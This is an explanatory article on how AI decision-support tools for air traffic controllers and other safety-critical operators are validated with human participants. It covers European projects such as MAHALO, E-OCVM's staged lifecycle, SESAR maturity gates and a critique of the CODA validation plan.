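# Validating AI decision support with human operators in safety-critical operations

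## What is being validated, and why operators must take part

Validating AI decision support means finding out whether an AI tool and its user together do a job safely and well enough for real operations. A decision support tool informs, alerts or recommends, while a person keeps the authority to decide. Air traffic controllers, airline pilots, power-grid engineers and doctors are all using or trialling such tools. Air traffic management has unusually formal methods for testing them, and its projects publish many of their plans and reports.

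An en-route controller looks after aircraft cruising between airports. Two of them are at the same altitude on converging tracks and will soon be closer than the required separation, usually five nautical miles in this kind of airspace. Controllers call this a conflict. A line on the radar screen shows an AI system's proposal to turn one of the aircraft fifteen degrees. The controller has seconds to accept the proposal, change it, or solve the conflict another way.

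*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports a human-in-the-loop exercise, a test in which real operators work with the tool on live or simulated tasks. As part of a European project called MAHALO, 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden received AI advice on resolving conflicts between aircraft. They could follow the advice as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. In the Swedish runs, they could also reject the advice and deal with the other aircraft.

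Before a validation exercise, somebody has to decide who watches for conflicts, who instructs the crew, whether the controller must answer every proposal, and what happens if the tool fails. These decisions belong in an operational concept, which describes who does what, with which tools and procedures, once the change is in place. In MAHALO, the AI agent accepted incoming flights, handed them on to the next sector and issued routine climb and descent clearances, while the controller supervised and had to respond to each conflict proposal. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for a document of this kind in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. The applicant must divide the tasks between user and system, state the conditions under which the system may operate, and cover scenarios in which the system performs worse than expected.

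### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that a system, used by its operators in its intended setting, meets the need its developers built it for. In the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference work, *Verification (glossary)* summarizes verification as "the system was built right", and *Validation (glossary)* summarizes validation as "the right system was built".

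The specification for the conflict tool might require it to display, within two seconds of detecting a conflict, a heading that keeps the two aircraft at least six miles apart. Engineers can verify both requirements on recorded traffic without a controller. The tool could still propose headings just when the controller is busiest on the radio, or tend to suggest turns that no controller in that sector would choose. If anyone finds these problems before the tool enters service, it will be during validation.

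Faisandier and Adcock, in *System Validation*, describe verification as a search for faults inside the system and validation as a test of whether the expected effect appears in the context of use. They also call validation the more subjective of the two, which seems right, since somebody has to judge whether a calmer sector justifies a slightly longer flight path. Their definitions do overlap, because they have validation show that a system satisfies its system requirements as well as its stakeholders' needs, and checking system requirements is difficult to tell apart from verification. For operational tools, it is useful to distinguish validation as a test of the intended use by the intended people. NASA's process has the anticipated operators or users perform the validation whenever possible.

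"Validation" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Machine-learning engineers use the word for checking a model against data held back from training, usually to tune it. EASA's guidance uses the word in both senses. A model with an excellent validation score in the engineers' sense may never have been used by an operator.

### Why the accuracy of the AI does not settle the matter

An accuracy score requires a known correct answer, and conflict resolution does not really have one. In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave fourteen Swedish controllers and trainees the same right-angle conflict four times each, hidden among other traffic. Some participants turned one aircraft and some turned both. Each experienced controller was consistent, but they disagreed with one another on whether the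 aircraft they turned should pass in front of the other or behind it. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that control traffic themselves. It argues that good controlling practice is so hard to quantify that testing requires human judgement and the scenario-generation methods common in automated driving are inadequate.

Even with a perfect answer key, the score would measure only the quality of the proposals. In a hypothetical example, suppose controllers working alone resolve 980 of every 1,000 conflicts well, and a tool proposes a good solution in 950 of them. Controllers accept three-quarters of the good proposals, and whenever they decline a proposal, they rely on their own judgement, which is as reliable as before. If they accept nine in ten of the bad proposals, about 50 conflicts in 1,000 end badly, compared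 with 20 without the tool. If they accept only one in ten, about 11 end badly. The same tool, with 95% accuracy, can therefore more than double the failures or nearly halve them, depending on how often controllers accept its bad proposals.

Real operators sometimes turn down good advice. In an earlier project, MUFASA, controllers received disguised replays of their own past solutions, believed that a machine had produced them, and rejected a quarter. Westin and colleagues looked for the cause but could not establish that it was distrust of machines. Controllers vary somewhat in how they solve the same conflict from one day to the next, and this variation alone could account for the rejections.

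Operators also accept advice that they disagree with. The experienced controllers in the 2015 study accepted 19 of 20 proposals, and two of six questionnaire respondents agreed that they had accepted advisories against their own view. This suggests that a high acceptance rate does not mean operators think the advice is good. It is weaker evidence about over-reliance (following the tool when it is wrong), because the experimenters had told everyone that each proposal would solve the conflict, so accepting one could do no harm. Testing over-reliance requires deliberately wrong advice.

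Validation is harder still when operators accept advice only in part. In one Italian MAHALO scenario, Westin and colleagues compared controllers whose usual separation margin was close to the AI's target with those who preferred a different margin. Both groups received the same advice, but the aircraft ended up flying differently. With the fullest explanation on screen, the median change to the proposed distance was zero in the first group and 2.57 nautical miles in the second.

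Operators also need time to read and judge a proposal. Trainees in the 2015 study took a median of 10.2 seconds to answer advice that differed from their own style on one display, and 13.3 seconds on a display with more information. The difference between the displays may be due to chance. The simulator ran at double speed, so the simulated traffic had moved on by about 20 to 27 seconds by the time a trainee answered. In real operations, the instruction must then reach the crew and the aircraft must turn.

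Power-grid operators call their limit for making a decision the "last time to decide", which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues define in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect itself in fifteen minutes and the remedy needs ten, the operator has five minutes to decide. If checking a correct recommendation takes six minutes, the remedy will come too late.

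The hardest loss to see is loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. A controller who lets a tool find and solve conflicts may look competent until the tool fails and the controller has to reconstruct the traffic situation from memory. Developers therefore have to measure situation awareness deliberately. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes how the German Aerospace Centre tried an AI cockpit assistant with 21 commercial pilots in autumn 2025 and assessed its effect on their situation awareness, workload and decision-making. The assistant comes from JARVIS, a European project that is also developing AI tools for air traffic controllers and airport operators.

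The operator, the tool and the procedure therefore have to be validated together. European air traffic law treats people, their equipment and the procedures they follow as one "functional system" (Regulation 2017/373, cited in EASA's guidance). In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asked for a workable role with training, alerting, override and recovery. Because procedures and training are part of what is validated, a new procedure or a shorter training course can invalidate a result even if the software stays the same. Faisandier and Adcock regard no result as definitive until the complete system runs in its real environment, which is one reason why projects test in stages and record a maturity level at each.

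The controller exercise in JARVIS shows how a comparison can separate the AI's contribution from other factors. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university, ran the first sessions with Airbus Defence and Space, using licensed en-route controllers who each had more than ten years' experience. They worked with conflict detection only, then with added advice based on expert judgement, and also with advice from an AI trained on real controllers' decisions. Had the team compared only conflict detection and the AI advice, it could not have told whether any benefit came from the AI or from having advice at all.

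### What different tools leave for the operator to do

Decision support tools vary widely in how much of the work they take over. EASA sorts aviation AI into levels by the function the system performs and the authority the user keeps. The table matches four common kinds of tool to those levels. EASA has no separate class for alerts, but they fit best with Level 1A, which covers support for gathering and analysing information.

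| What the tool does | Example | What remains for the operator | EASA level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Predicts how fast an aircraft will climb | Notice the information, interpret it, think of an action and carry it out | 1A |
| Alerts | Warns that two aircraft will come too close | Judge whether the warning is real and urgent, then find a response | 1A |
| Recommends | Proposes a heading or a radio frequency | Check the proposal against the alternatives in the time left, then use, change or replace it | 1B |
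| Acts unless stopped | Continues an automatic landing unless the pilot breaks it off | Watch the system, notice a bad action and intervene in time | 2A or 2B |

The last row, Level 2, is at the edge of decision support because the system can choose and carry out actions, though the user can override any of them. At 2A the user keeps full authority, whereas at 2B some decisions pass to the system. A person is formally in charge in both cases but can use that authority only if they spot a problem early enough, so an exercise for such a tool has to include actions that operators need to stop. Level 3 goes further, to operations in which the user may be remote or absent, and EASA (2026) opened a consultation on proposed guidance for it in June.

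Many products do several of these things at once, and EASA classifies a system by the highest level it reaches. The MAHALO agent would probably count as Level 2 because it issued routine clearances by itself, although its conflict advice alone looks like 1B. Validating only the advice would miss any effect the automatic clearances had on the controller's attention.

Recommendation tools also differ in what they show the operator. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission system operator. GridOptions presents evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a conventional tool would offer one recommendation to accept or reject. This is meant to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the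 tool. It also gives operators more to read, and only an exercise with operators under time pressure can show whether the benefit outweighs the extra reading.

### Who decides what on the evidence

The developer has to decide whether to change the tool, drop it or put it through a harder test. Developers usually do their own verification. For validation, Faisandier and Adcock look to experts from outside the development team, and *Validation*, guidance from the US Defense Acquisition University (DAU), likewise describes independent testers as typical. This is probably because people who have spent years on a tool know how to use it well and want it to pass.

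The operating organisation, such as an air navigation service provider, airline, grid company or hospital, decides whether to put the tool into service, and with what procedures, training and limits. European air traffic service providers must compare the estimated risk of a change with their safety criteria and allow for the uncertainty in the estimate. They also have a business interest in controllers' workload, because airspace capacity depends heavily on how much traffic a controller can sustain. A tool that controllers like but that doesn't reduce their workload may therefore disappoint the provider that paid for it.

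Operators supply much of the evidence, and they must also judge whether they can do the job with the tool and still answer for the result, because EASA treats accountability as unchanged at Levels 1 and 2. The agency expects end-user representatives to take part in planning, design, verification, validation and approval, and expects the applicant to document their involvement. Controllers who first see a tool in its final test can refuse it, but by then they can do little to fix the concept.

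The regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough to permit the use, and on what conditions. EASA suggests that authorities ask what the system should not do, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge cases as well as normal ones, and whether the expected human role is realistic in all of them. The last question is perhaps the hardest to answer from documents, because it is easy to write that the controller will monitor the system and intervene when necessary. The regulator needs to see evidence that controllers actually do this.

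Before the first run, the team writes a validation plan that states what the parties want to find out, which exercises and measures will show it, and what result will count as success. Afterwards, a validation report compares the results with those criteria. The report on a conflict-resolution exercise that the SESAR Joint Undertaking ran for the European air traffic research programme drew on over-the-shoulder observation of the controllers, questionnaires, debriefings and system logs.

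## The staged methodology for validating an operational concept

A validation report usually covers one version of a tool on one simulator, but a tool changes a great deal between its first sketch and its use in a control room. European air traffic researchers therefore validate in stages, from inexpensive studies of a rough idea to trials of a near-final system at realistic workstations. After each stage, someone decides whether the evidence justifies paying for the next. This method is called the European Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM). EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic, developed it with research partners in the mid-2000s, and the SESAR research programme later based its own rules on it.

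### Origins in MAEVA

In the early 2000s the European Commission was funding many separate projects to test new air traffic concepts, and it sponsored another, MAEVA, to give them a common validation strategy. CORDIS's *A Master ATM European Validation Plan* describes MAEVA's main product, a handbook that divides an exercise into five steps. The team defines its aims, objectives and hypotheses; prepares the plan and the runs; carries out the runs and takes measurements; analyses the results; and draws and circulates conclusions. According to *What is E-OCVM* (2007), a short online history, the steps came from an earlier EUROCONTROL project, DEVAM.

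MAEVA's researchers also monitored the other projects, and their findings suggest that a team could carry out all five steps competently and still give an air navigation service provider no good reason to invest in the concept. No project had completed the main safety process, ED-78A, and none had examined security or environmental effects. Cost-benefit analysis was limited, partly because airlines would not share commercially sensitive data. Concepts from earlier projects had failed to reach operations because the organisations that would have to pay for them did not want to invest.

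Smith, Cavanagh and Twigger (2022) remember the period similarly in *Thinking Validation*, an article in ATC Network's *ATC Special Bulletin Series*. They recall that many small projects worked independently, set objectives and recorded results inconsistently, and gave decision makers too little clear information. All three work for Think, a consultancy that co-wrote E-OCVM.

EUROCONTROL and the coordination project CAATS merged proposals for improving the MAEVA handbook into the first edition of E-OCVM. *What is E-OCVM* dates its development to 2004, but Smith and colleagues date it to 2005. Borkenhagen, Makins and Valmorisco (2006), in *The "European" Operational Concept Validation Methodology (E-OCVM)*, already described it as a "standard" for all European air traffic management research projects. EUROCONTROL published version 3 in 2010 and had not replaced it when Smith and colleagues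 wrote their article.

### The lifecycle, the planning steps and the cases

E-OCVM kept MAEVA's stepwise planning and added a lifecycle for the concept and a way of grouping the evidence.

The lifecycle has eight phases. In V0, the aviation community identifies a need, for instance that a group of sectors will run out of capacity within ten years. In V1, researchers set the scope by describing a concept that might meet the need and looking for its likely benefits and risks. In V2, they find out whether the concept is feasible, usually with prototypes and simulations. In V3, pre-industrial development and integration, they bring it to the point where a manufacturer could turn it into a product. V4 is industrialisation, V5 deployment, V6 operation and V7 decommissioning. E-OCVM concentrates on V1 to V3, presumably because researchers can still change the design at a bearable cost after a bad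 result in those phases.

The planning steps repeat in each phase, with harder questions each time. A V1 team might ask whether controllers spend enough time solving conflicts for a tool to be worth having. By V3, the team might ask whether controllers using the tool can handle 10% more traffic without losing situation awareness. The questions have to suit the phase. V1 is too early for a precise cost-benefit analysis, and a workshop at which controllers say they like the idea would provide far too little evidence for V3.

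E-OCVM addresses the problem of the provider with no reason to buy by grouping the evidence into cases. Each case collects the evidence relevant to one kind of decision, such as whether the concept is safe, whether people can do the work it gives them, or whether it repays its cost. One simulation run can provide evidence for several cases. If controllers using a new tool accept more aircraft into a sector but twice let two aircraft come too close, the traffic figures go into the business case and the two losses of separation go into the safety case. Somebody then has to consider both results together, which is less likely when an economist and a safety analyst write separate reports for different readers.

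Much of the guidance on individual cases came from outside E-OCVM itself. CAATS (2006) lists good practices for safety and for human factors, along with a business case study, among its products, and Pasquini and Scholte (2009) revised the safety guidance for a successor project. For the human side, EUROCONTROL's *Support Material for Human Factors Case application* (2011) sets out five stages. Applied to a tool that advises controllers on headings, they might run as follows:

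1. Scoping and fact-finding. The team works out whose job changes. In many control centres two controllers share a sector: one talks to the aircraft, and the other plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors.
2. Benefits and issues. The tool could save time on routine conflicts. It could also leave the controller on the radio with a weaker picture of the traffic.
3. Mitigation planning and clarification of the benefits. The designers might hold back a proposal while the controller is speaking to a crew.
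4. Requirements and validation needs. "Hold back proposals during transmissions" becomes a requirement, and whether the delay uses up too much of the time left to act becomes something to test.
5. Monitoring and management of the case as the design changes.

The fourth stage matters most for validation because it turns a concern raised in a meeting into a question that must be tested in an exercise.

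### How SESAR turns the phases into gates

SESAR (2015) matched the E-OCVM phases to technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the framework for its SESAR 2020 programme. TRLs are a nine-point scale that NASA devised in the 1970s and EU research programmes now use for all kinds of technology. V1 corresponds to TRL2 (a formulated concept), V2 to TRL4 (roughly, a concept that works in the laboratory) and V3 to TRL6 (a demonstration in a realistic environment). A large-scale demonstration at TRL7 can follow, using early versions of the end users' own systems.

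Each phase ends at a maturity gate, a meeting to check the results against set criteria and decide whether the work may continue. The 2015 framework has five gates.

| Gate | Level | Main evidence | What a pass allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER/IR | V1 (TRL2), sometimes incomplete | Initial description of the concept; validation report | Move from exploratory to industrial research |
| V1 | Full V1 (TRL2) | Description of the operational service and its environment; validation report; plan for V2 | Start V2 |
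| V2 | V2 (TRL4) | Validation report; performance assessment and cost-benefit analysis; operational requirements; plan for V3 | Start V3 |
| V3 | V3 (TRL6) | Updated report, performance assessment and cost-benefit analysis; operational and technical requirements | Move to industrialisation and deployment |
| Demo | TRL7 | Demonstration report | Move to industrialisation and deployment, with readiness for wide use confirmed |

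A project can skip Gate V1 if it already showed full V1 maturity at the ER/IR gate. The evidence at Gates V1 and V2 includes the plan for the next phase, so at Gate V2, for example, the reviewers have to accept the V3 plan as well as the V2 findings.

The current programme, SESAR 3, uses TRLs rather than V phases, but the logic is much the same. SESAR 3 JU's *SESAR 3 Joint Undertaking Project Handbook* (2022) requires each project to confirm its starting level within three months, assess its own maturity before every yearly review, and go through an exit gate at the end. The project manager supplies the evidence, and the Joint Undertaking organises and chairs the gate and records the decision. Each maturity criterion refers to a specific deliverable or section of one, so a reviewer can trace a claim such as "controllers can manage the workload" to the pages that are supposed to support it.

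The Joint Undertaking, which chairs the gate, has some stake in the outcome because it is a partnership of the EU, EUROCONTROL and more than 50 aviation organisations, including service providers and manufacturers of the kind that develop these tools. It can bring in outside experts to assess the documents, and it tells projects to involve EASA and national authorities where their work raises regulatory issues. But the regulators do not make the decision at the gate, and a tool that passes at TRL6 still needs certification and approval, under different rules, before anyone can use it on live traffic.

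A project can miss its target without failing. Under the 2015 framework, a team can repeat the loop within the same phase, changing the design and rerunning the exercise. Under the 2022 handbook, the team must justify the level it reached, and the gate confirms that level instead. A concept that aimed for TRL6 but reached TRL4 stays at TRL4, with recommendations specific enough to be checked at the next gate. SESAR 3 JU also accepts that research may show an application to be entirely unsuitable. This is a sensible way to treat research, but when a gate can always award a lower level, there is less need to stop a project.

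### An imaginary tool at the gates

Suppose that a service provider, a manufacturer and a university want to develop the tool from the opening example, which draws a proposed heading on the controller's radar screen. Their project is invented, but in 2022 SESAR did invite projects to bring AI-based conflict detection and resolution for controllers to TRL6, according to CORDIS's *Industrial Research & Validation for Master Plan Phase C Air-ground Integration*.

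In V1 the team writes down what the tool and the controller each do. The tool proposes a heading about five minutes before a predicted conflict, and the controller accepts it, changes it or ignores it. The university runs an early model on a month of recorded traffic and shows the results to eight controllers in a workshop. They find most of the proposals reasonable, but notice that the tool keeps turning aircraft towards a military training area that is active on weekday mornings, which nobody had put in the data. The team corrects this, estimates how much time the tool might save, and takes its concept, report and V2 plan to the gate. The project passes even though no controller has yet used the tool under time pressure, which is acceptable at TRL2.

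In V2, the team tests a prototype in a real-time simulation. The same controllers work matched traffic with the tool (the solution scenario) and without it (the reference scenario). On average, they solve conflicts sooner with the tool. In the busiest runs, however, proposals appear while the controller is talking to a crew, and several controllers accept them without checking for a third aircraft nearby. The team could hold the proposals back or have the planning controller screen them first. It chooses screening, which changes two people's jobs instead of one. The first simulation did not test this revised concept, so the team repeats the exercise before asking for a gate review. This redesign fits SESAR's framework, which includes the design of roles and procedures, as well as interfaces, in V2.

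The reviewers at Gate V2 are satisfied with the repeated exercise but not with the plan for V3, which covers only nominal conditions. The team adds runs with thunderstorms, a failed radio and a tool that stops without warning. If the team had not added these runs, it would have discovered the omission only after an expensive V3 campaign.

For V3, the manufacturer builds the tool into a platform close to its commercial product, and controllers from three sectors train on it before the measured runs. The runs go well in two sectors, but in the third, where many aircraft are climbing out of a large airport, the model mispredicts climb rates and the planning controllers forward several bad proposals. The gate review confirms TRL4 for the concept as written. The team can improve the model and repeat the V3 exercise, or ask to limit the concept to sectors where most traffic flies level. Limiting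 the concept would be quicker, but the team would have to rewrite the operational description and requirements to match, and the cost-benefit analysis would lose a third of its sectors.

Reviewers at the gates caught these problems because each one had appeared in an exercise or a plan. They would have missed a weakness that showed up only in a project's internal results. SESAR 3 JU does not require projects to hand over the verification results of their prototypes and test platforms, though it expects them to take those results into account. That may be harmless for conventional software, but the results for an AI tool could include the model's error rates on different kinds of traffic, which would have given an early warning about the climbing aircraft. Unless a maturity criterion calls for such figures, the reviewers might never see them.

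### The objection that E-OCVM predates AI

E-OCVM was last updated in 2010, before the rapid growth of machine learning, and some of its own authors think this matters. Smith and colleagues argue that the method has historically suited concepts that improve procedures or give people computer aids in their existing jobs, but AI may change those jobs. They add that a learning system's benefits will vary after deployment with its time in service and the quality of its input data. They fear that today's validation will miss problems "lurking below the surface" and carry the risk into implementation. Their firm, a consultancy that works on validation, has a commercial interest in saying that validation needs more work. But the firm also helped to write the method they are criticising, and they still call its fundamentals robust.

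The two halves of the objection are not equally strong. The staged method already has a place for work on changing roles, as the planning controller's new screening duty showed, but it cannot guarantee that a project will use it. A team that thinks of its product as an aid to the existing controller will write validation objectives for that role, and the gate will then check those objectives. The reference scenario is also a problem. Comparing work with and without the tool is straightforward when the job stays the same, but when the tool takes over most conflict detection and the controller mainly supervises, the two scenarios involve different jobs, and a lower workload score may mean only that the person is doing less.

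Variation after deployment is a more fundamental problem, because V1 to V3 end before operations begin. The imaginary tool's proposals can get worse even if its model stays fixed, for example when a new route structure changes the traffic. If the provider retrains the model every year, the TRL6 evidence applies only to an earlier version. The lifecycle includes an operations phase, V6, but a project still needs a rule for deciding which changes send the tool back for validation, and to which gate. A retrained model that proposes slightly different headings might need only a repeat of the recorded-traffic tests, while one that starts proposing altitude changes would probably need new simulator trials with controllers.

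SESAR has responded partly by funding new methods. In a 2023 research call, published on CORDIS, it asked for ways to quantify how higher automation, including AI-based tools, affects safety and resilience. Projects were to extend earlier work on en-route control to other environments and higher levels of automation. SESAR 3 also has a fast track, in which a project can start at TRL2 and aim for TRL7, testing quick prototypes with end users along the way. This suits the speed at which AI models change, but it leaves less time between stages to understand a bad result.

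The most developed proposal comes from HUCAN, a SESAR project on certifying highly automated air traffic systems. *HUCAN* (Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues) describes "certification-aware design", in which developers consider from the early stages what a certifier will want. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) presents the assessment framework that grew out of the project. Stroeve and Everdij work at NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre that also helped EUROCONTROL develop E-OCVM.

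The NLR framework centers on a seven-step cycle. Assessors judge how the whole system of people, procedures and AI performs in critical scenarios, then weigh the combined result, including its uncertainties and trade-offs. They rate ten areas as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, societal sustainability and environmental sustainability. "Tolerable" means a middling result that the developers might accept in exchange for a better one elsewhere. After each cycle, the developers either change the design at the same level of maturity or refine it at a higher one.

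Several of these areas would fit into E-OCVM's cases. Adding accountability, responsibility and liability responds more directly to changing roles. If a planning controller passes on a bad proposal and a colleague acts on it, the safety case will record a loss of separation, but it may not establish which of them is accountable, or whether the manufacturer is. That question is much easier to settle while the procedure is still a draft.

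Stroeve and colleagues also doubt that traditional safety analysis is enough by itself. Fault trees and similar techniques were developed for physical parts that break. With an AI adviser, an accident might happen without anything breaking. For example, the tool proposes a safe heading, the controller takes a few seconds longer than usual to read it, the crew asks for a repeat, and by the time the aircraft turns, the heading is no longer safe. An assessor who examined each component separately would find all of them working. This is a good argument for analysing scenarios in which people and systems interact over time. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that it applies to older tools too.

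The framework tracks maturity with both TRLs and human readiness levels (HRLs). HRLs also run from 1 to 9, but they rate how far the developers have adapted the system to the people who will use it and tested the result. A system's two levels can differ. The heading tool might run faultlessly on the manufacturer's platform, which would support TRL6, but have an HRL no higher than 4 because the training course is untried and the procedure for a disagreement between the two controllers exists only on paper. SESAR already requires a human performance assessment, so a careful reviewer should find this gap anyway, but a separate HRL makes it harder to overlook and helps the project manager see which half of the work is behind. The HRL would be less useful if projects came to copy the TRL figure.

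Stroeve and colleagues illustrate the framework with the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, an AI tool that another project, HAIKU, developed to help controllers sequence aircraft. They chose a research prototype, at TRL 5–6, because they say no AI system with a medium level of automation is yet active in aviation operations. They conclude that the framework is viable, but describe the example as a first step towards empirical validation and its insights as qualitative. That seems the right level of confidence for one use case assessed by the framework's own developers. A stronger test would have separate teams assess the same tool, one using the framework and the other using SESAR's ordinary assessments, and then compare the problems each team found.

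The framework also excludes adaptive and generative AI. It can therefore help with a sequencing or heading tool whose model stays fixed between releases, even if introducing it reorganizes controllers' jobs. Smith and colleagues' second point still holds for a tool that keeps learning from live traffic.

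## What a validation plan fixes in advance

SESAR 3 JU defines a validation plan as a description of how a project will prepare and carry out its exercises to achieve its validation objectives. The plan has to include the exercises "required and sufficient" to take the concept from its starting maturity level to its target level. Its appendices hold the plans for assessing safety and human performance. Sufficiency is the harder condition to meet, because a team can run several good exercises and still leave an objective untested.

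Writing the plan early keeps the team from interpreting mixed results too optimistically. Suppose controllers with a new tool report less workload but take longer to solve conflicts. Without criteria set in advance, the team can announce a success on workload and recommend further study of the delay. If the plan sets limits for both, the team has to report a failure when the time to solve conflicts exceeds its limit.

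### From a research need to a measurement

A good plan lets the reader trace each question to the data that will answer it. The table shows this for one question about the imaginary heading tool, using invented figures.

| Link | Example | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Research need | Does the tool free enough of the controller's time to be worth buying? | The team measures whatever is easy to measure |
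| Validation objective | Assess the tool's effect on workload in busy en-route sectors | People disagree about what the exercise is for |
| Success criterion | Average workload at least one point lower with the tool, and no controller more than one point higher | Almost any result can pass |
| Indicator | The controller's own workload rating from 1 to 10, averaged over the run | Two analysts get different answers from the same run |
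| Exercise | Eight controllers work matched traffic with and without the tool | The objective stays on paper |
| Data source | A prompt on the screen every five minutes, with the answers logged | The team discovers after the runs that it has no record |

SESAR 3 JU tells projects to define an indicator only with a specific performance objective in mind. It also notes that indicators are usually calculated rather than measured directly. Cost per flight, for example, is total cost divided by the number of flights, so a team that wants this indicator has to record both.

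A reviewer can read the chain down from the research needs to find questions that no exercise will answer, or up from the data to find measurements that serve no question. Such measurements take up controllers' time and tempt the team to search them afterwards for something favourable.

### CODA's objectives and criteria

CODA is a SESAR project to develop a digital assistant for en-route controllers. Its *Exploratory Research Plan (ERP)* (2024) describes how the assistant should work. Sensors estimate the controller's current workload, stress, fatigue and vigilance. One model predicts which tasks the coming traffic will create, and another predicts how the controller's mental state will change. If the models predict an overload, the assistant can propose handing some tasks to an AI tool, splitting the sector, or asking network managers to regulate the traffic.

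The project started at TRL1 and aimed for TRL2, so its plan follows SESAR's format for early ideas. SESAR 3 JU does not require such a plan to show that its exercises are sufficient to reach the target level. The CODA team still wrote a full set of objectives, criteria and variables, so the plan is useful to examine.

The team listed ten research needs and set five objectives.

| Effect to assess | Success criteria | Variable the team planned to measure |
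|---|---|---|
| Human performance | Ten statements, such as "I understand my tasks" (paraphrased), each needing favourable feedback from 60% of controllers | Workload, situation awareness, stress, fatigue, attention |
| Capacity | Throughput "slightly improved" | Flights through the sector per unit of time |
| Operational efficiency | Flight time, fuel burn and deviation from the planned duration all "slightly decreased" | Deviation from the planned duration |
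| Safety | The level of safety maintained | Number of mid-air collisions |
| Cost efficiency | Flights per controller-hour "slightly increased" | Flights per controller-hour |

Every objective applies only to nominal conditions.

These objectives do not test several of the research needs. The most basic need, to find out whether anyone can build an assistant that allocates tasks according to the controller's mental state, has no objective. Three others concern whether the task model predicts well, whether the mental-state model predicts well, and how much explanation controllers need. CODA assigns all three to operational efficiency, where the criteria cover only flight time, fuel and keeping to the planned duration. Flights could burn slightly less fuel even if both models were useless, perhaps because an AI tool suggested shorter routes.

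The team planned to test the models by checking the task predictions against recorded traffic and comparing predicted mental states with measured ones in a simulation. The main list of objectives leaves out these tests, so a busy gate reviewer might miss them. The gap is more serious for the question about explanation, because controllers were to use the assistant with different kinds of explanation but no criterion compares them.

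The human performance criteria set a threshold of 60%, but it applies to controllers' opinions. These are good evidence of whether the procedures feel workable but poor evidence of situation awareness, because a controller who has overlooked an aircraft does not know to report it. The team also planned to use sensors and standard workload questionnaires, but none of the human performance criteria includes their results. Some of the wording is also unclear: controllers have to say that the system "positively supported" their stress, which presumably means that it kept their stress down. Nor does the plan specify whether the 60% refers to people or to answers pooled over several runs, which matters because 60% of four controllers is not a whole number of people.

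The word "slightly" is a separate problem because it sets no minimum. A 0.1% fall in fuel burn would meet the criterion but could easily be due to chance. The plan also doesn't specify what to conclude if fuel burn falls and flight time rises.

The safety measure is the weakest in the CODA plan. Mid-air collisions are so rare that a team should expect none in a week of simulation, with or without the assistant, so both counts would be zero and the criterion would pass. The measure may come from a misreading of SESAR's safety indicator, the estimated number of accidents per year to which air traffic management contributes. An analyst estimates that figure with a risk model, whereas the CODA plan calls for a count. Losses of separation and short-term conflict alerts would have been more informative, and the simulator the team chose can detect short-term conflicts and record data.

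### Exercises, variables and assumptions

The plan has three main exercises, with smaller workshops and technical tests between them:

- In December 2023, an online workshop introduced the concept to the project's advisory board and collected its opinions.
- In October 2024, two controllers were to work nine traffic samples each without the assistant, so that the team could compare their measured mental states with the model's predictions.
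- In March 2025, four controllers were to try the integrated system in a real-time simulation.

Testing the parts before the whole is sensible. If the March simulation had come first and gone badly, the team could not have known whether the predictions, the display or the choice of remedy was at fault.

The workshop shows why the date of a plan matters. Its criteria require favourable opinions from 60% of the board's experts, but the plan was first drafted in March 2024, eleven weeks after the workshop. The team may have agreed the threshold earlier in another document, but a reader cannot tell from this one whether the threshold was set before or after the votes. Most of the organisations on the attendance list were also partners in the project, and CODA does not say whether their opinions counted towards the 60%.

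The criterion for the October simulation is that the "tendency" of the measured workload, stress, vigilance and fatigue should be "coherent" with the predictions. A minimum correlation, or a maximum number of missed overloads, would have left less room for interpretation. The team also reserved the right to adjust the model's thresholds after seeing the results. Developers often do this, but the October data then can't serve as an independent test of the adjusted model, so the March simulation has to provide one.

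The plan separates what the team changes (whether the controller has the assistant), what it measures (the variables in the table above) and what it holds constant or accounts for. The last group reasonably includes age, experience, airspace structure and type of scenario. It also includes the number of instructions the controller gives per flight, which looks like a mistake. An assistant that takes over some of the controller's tasks should change that number, so holding it constant would hide part of the effect the team wants to see.

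CODA also lists four assumptions and rates the impact of each as high:

1. The controllers have the right training and competence.
2. The simulated environment represents current operations.
3. Controllers can be monitored in real time.
4. Somebody will develop AI assistants for air traffic control and put them into use.

The team can make sure the first assumption holds by choosing and training its participants. The second is doubtful because the planned simulations leave out the planning controller. According to the plan, the third depends on more than technology, since controllers may not accept having their mental state recorded and someone has to manage the data. The fourth lies entirely outside the project. A validation plan should state what happens to the result if an assumption of this kind turns out to be false. If the fourth were false, CODA would have very little to hand tasks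 to.

### Four controllers and a borrowed baseline

The March simulation is set in a high-altitude sector near Madrid. It has one controller, a "pseudo-pilot" who plays the crews over a simulated radio, and a separate screen for the assistant's explanations. Traffic rises steadily in one of the three planned samples, rises steeply in another, and rises steeply and then falls steeply in the third. Each run lasts about 50 minutes, followed by a questionnaire.

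The AI tools that the assistant hands tasks to need not exist. The team could use tools its partners already had or fake them with the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a hidden person plays the machine. This is reasonable for a project validating when to hand over tasks, not the tools that receive them. But a skilled person playing an AI will probably make fewer strange mistakes than a real AI would, so the controllers' opinions of the teamwork may be too favourable.

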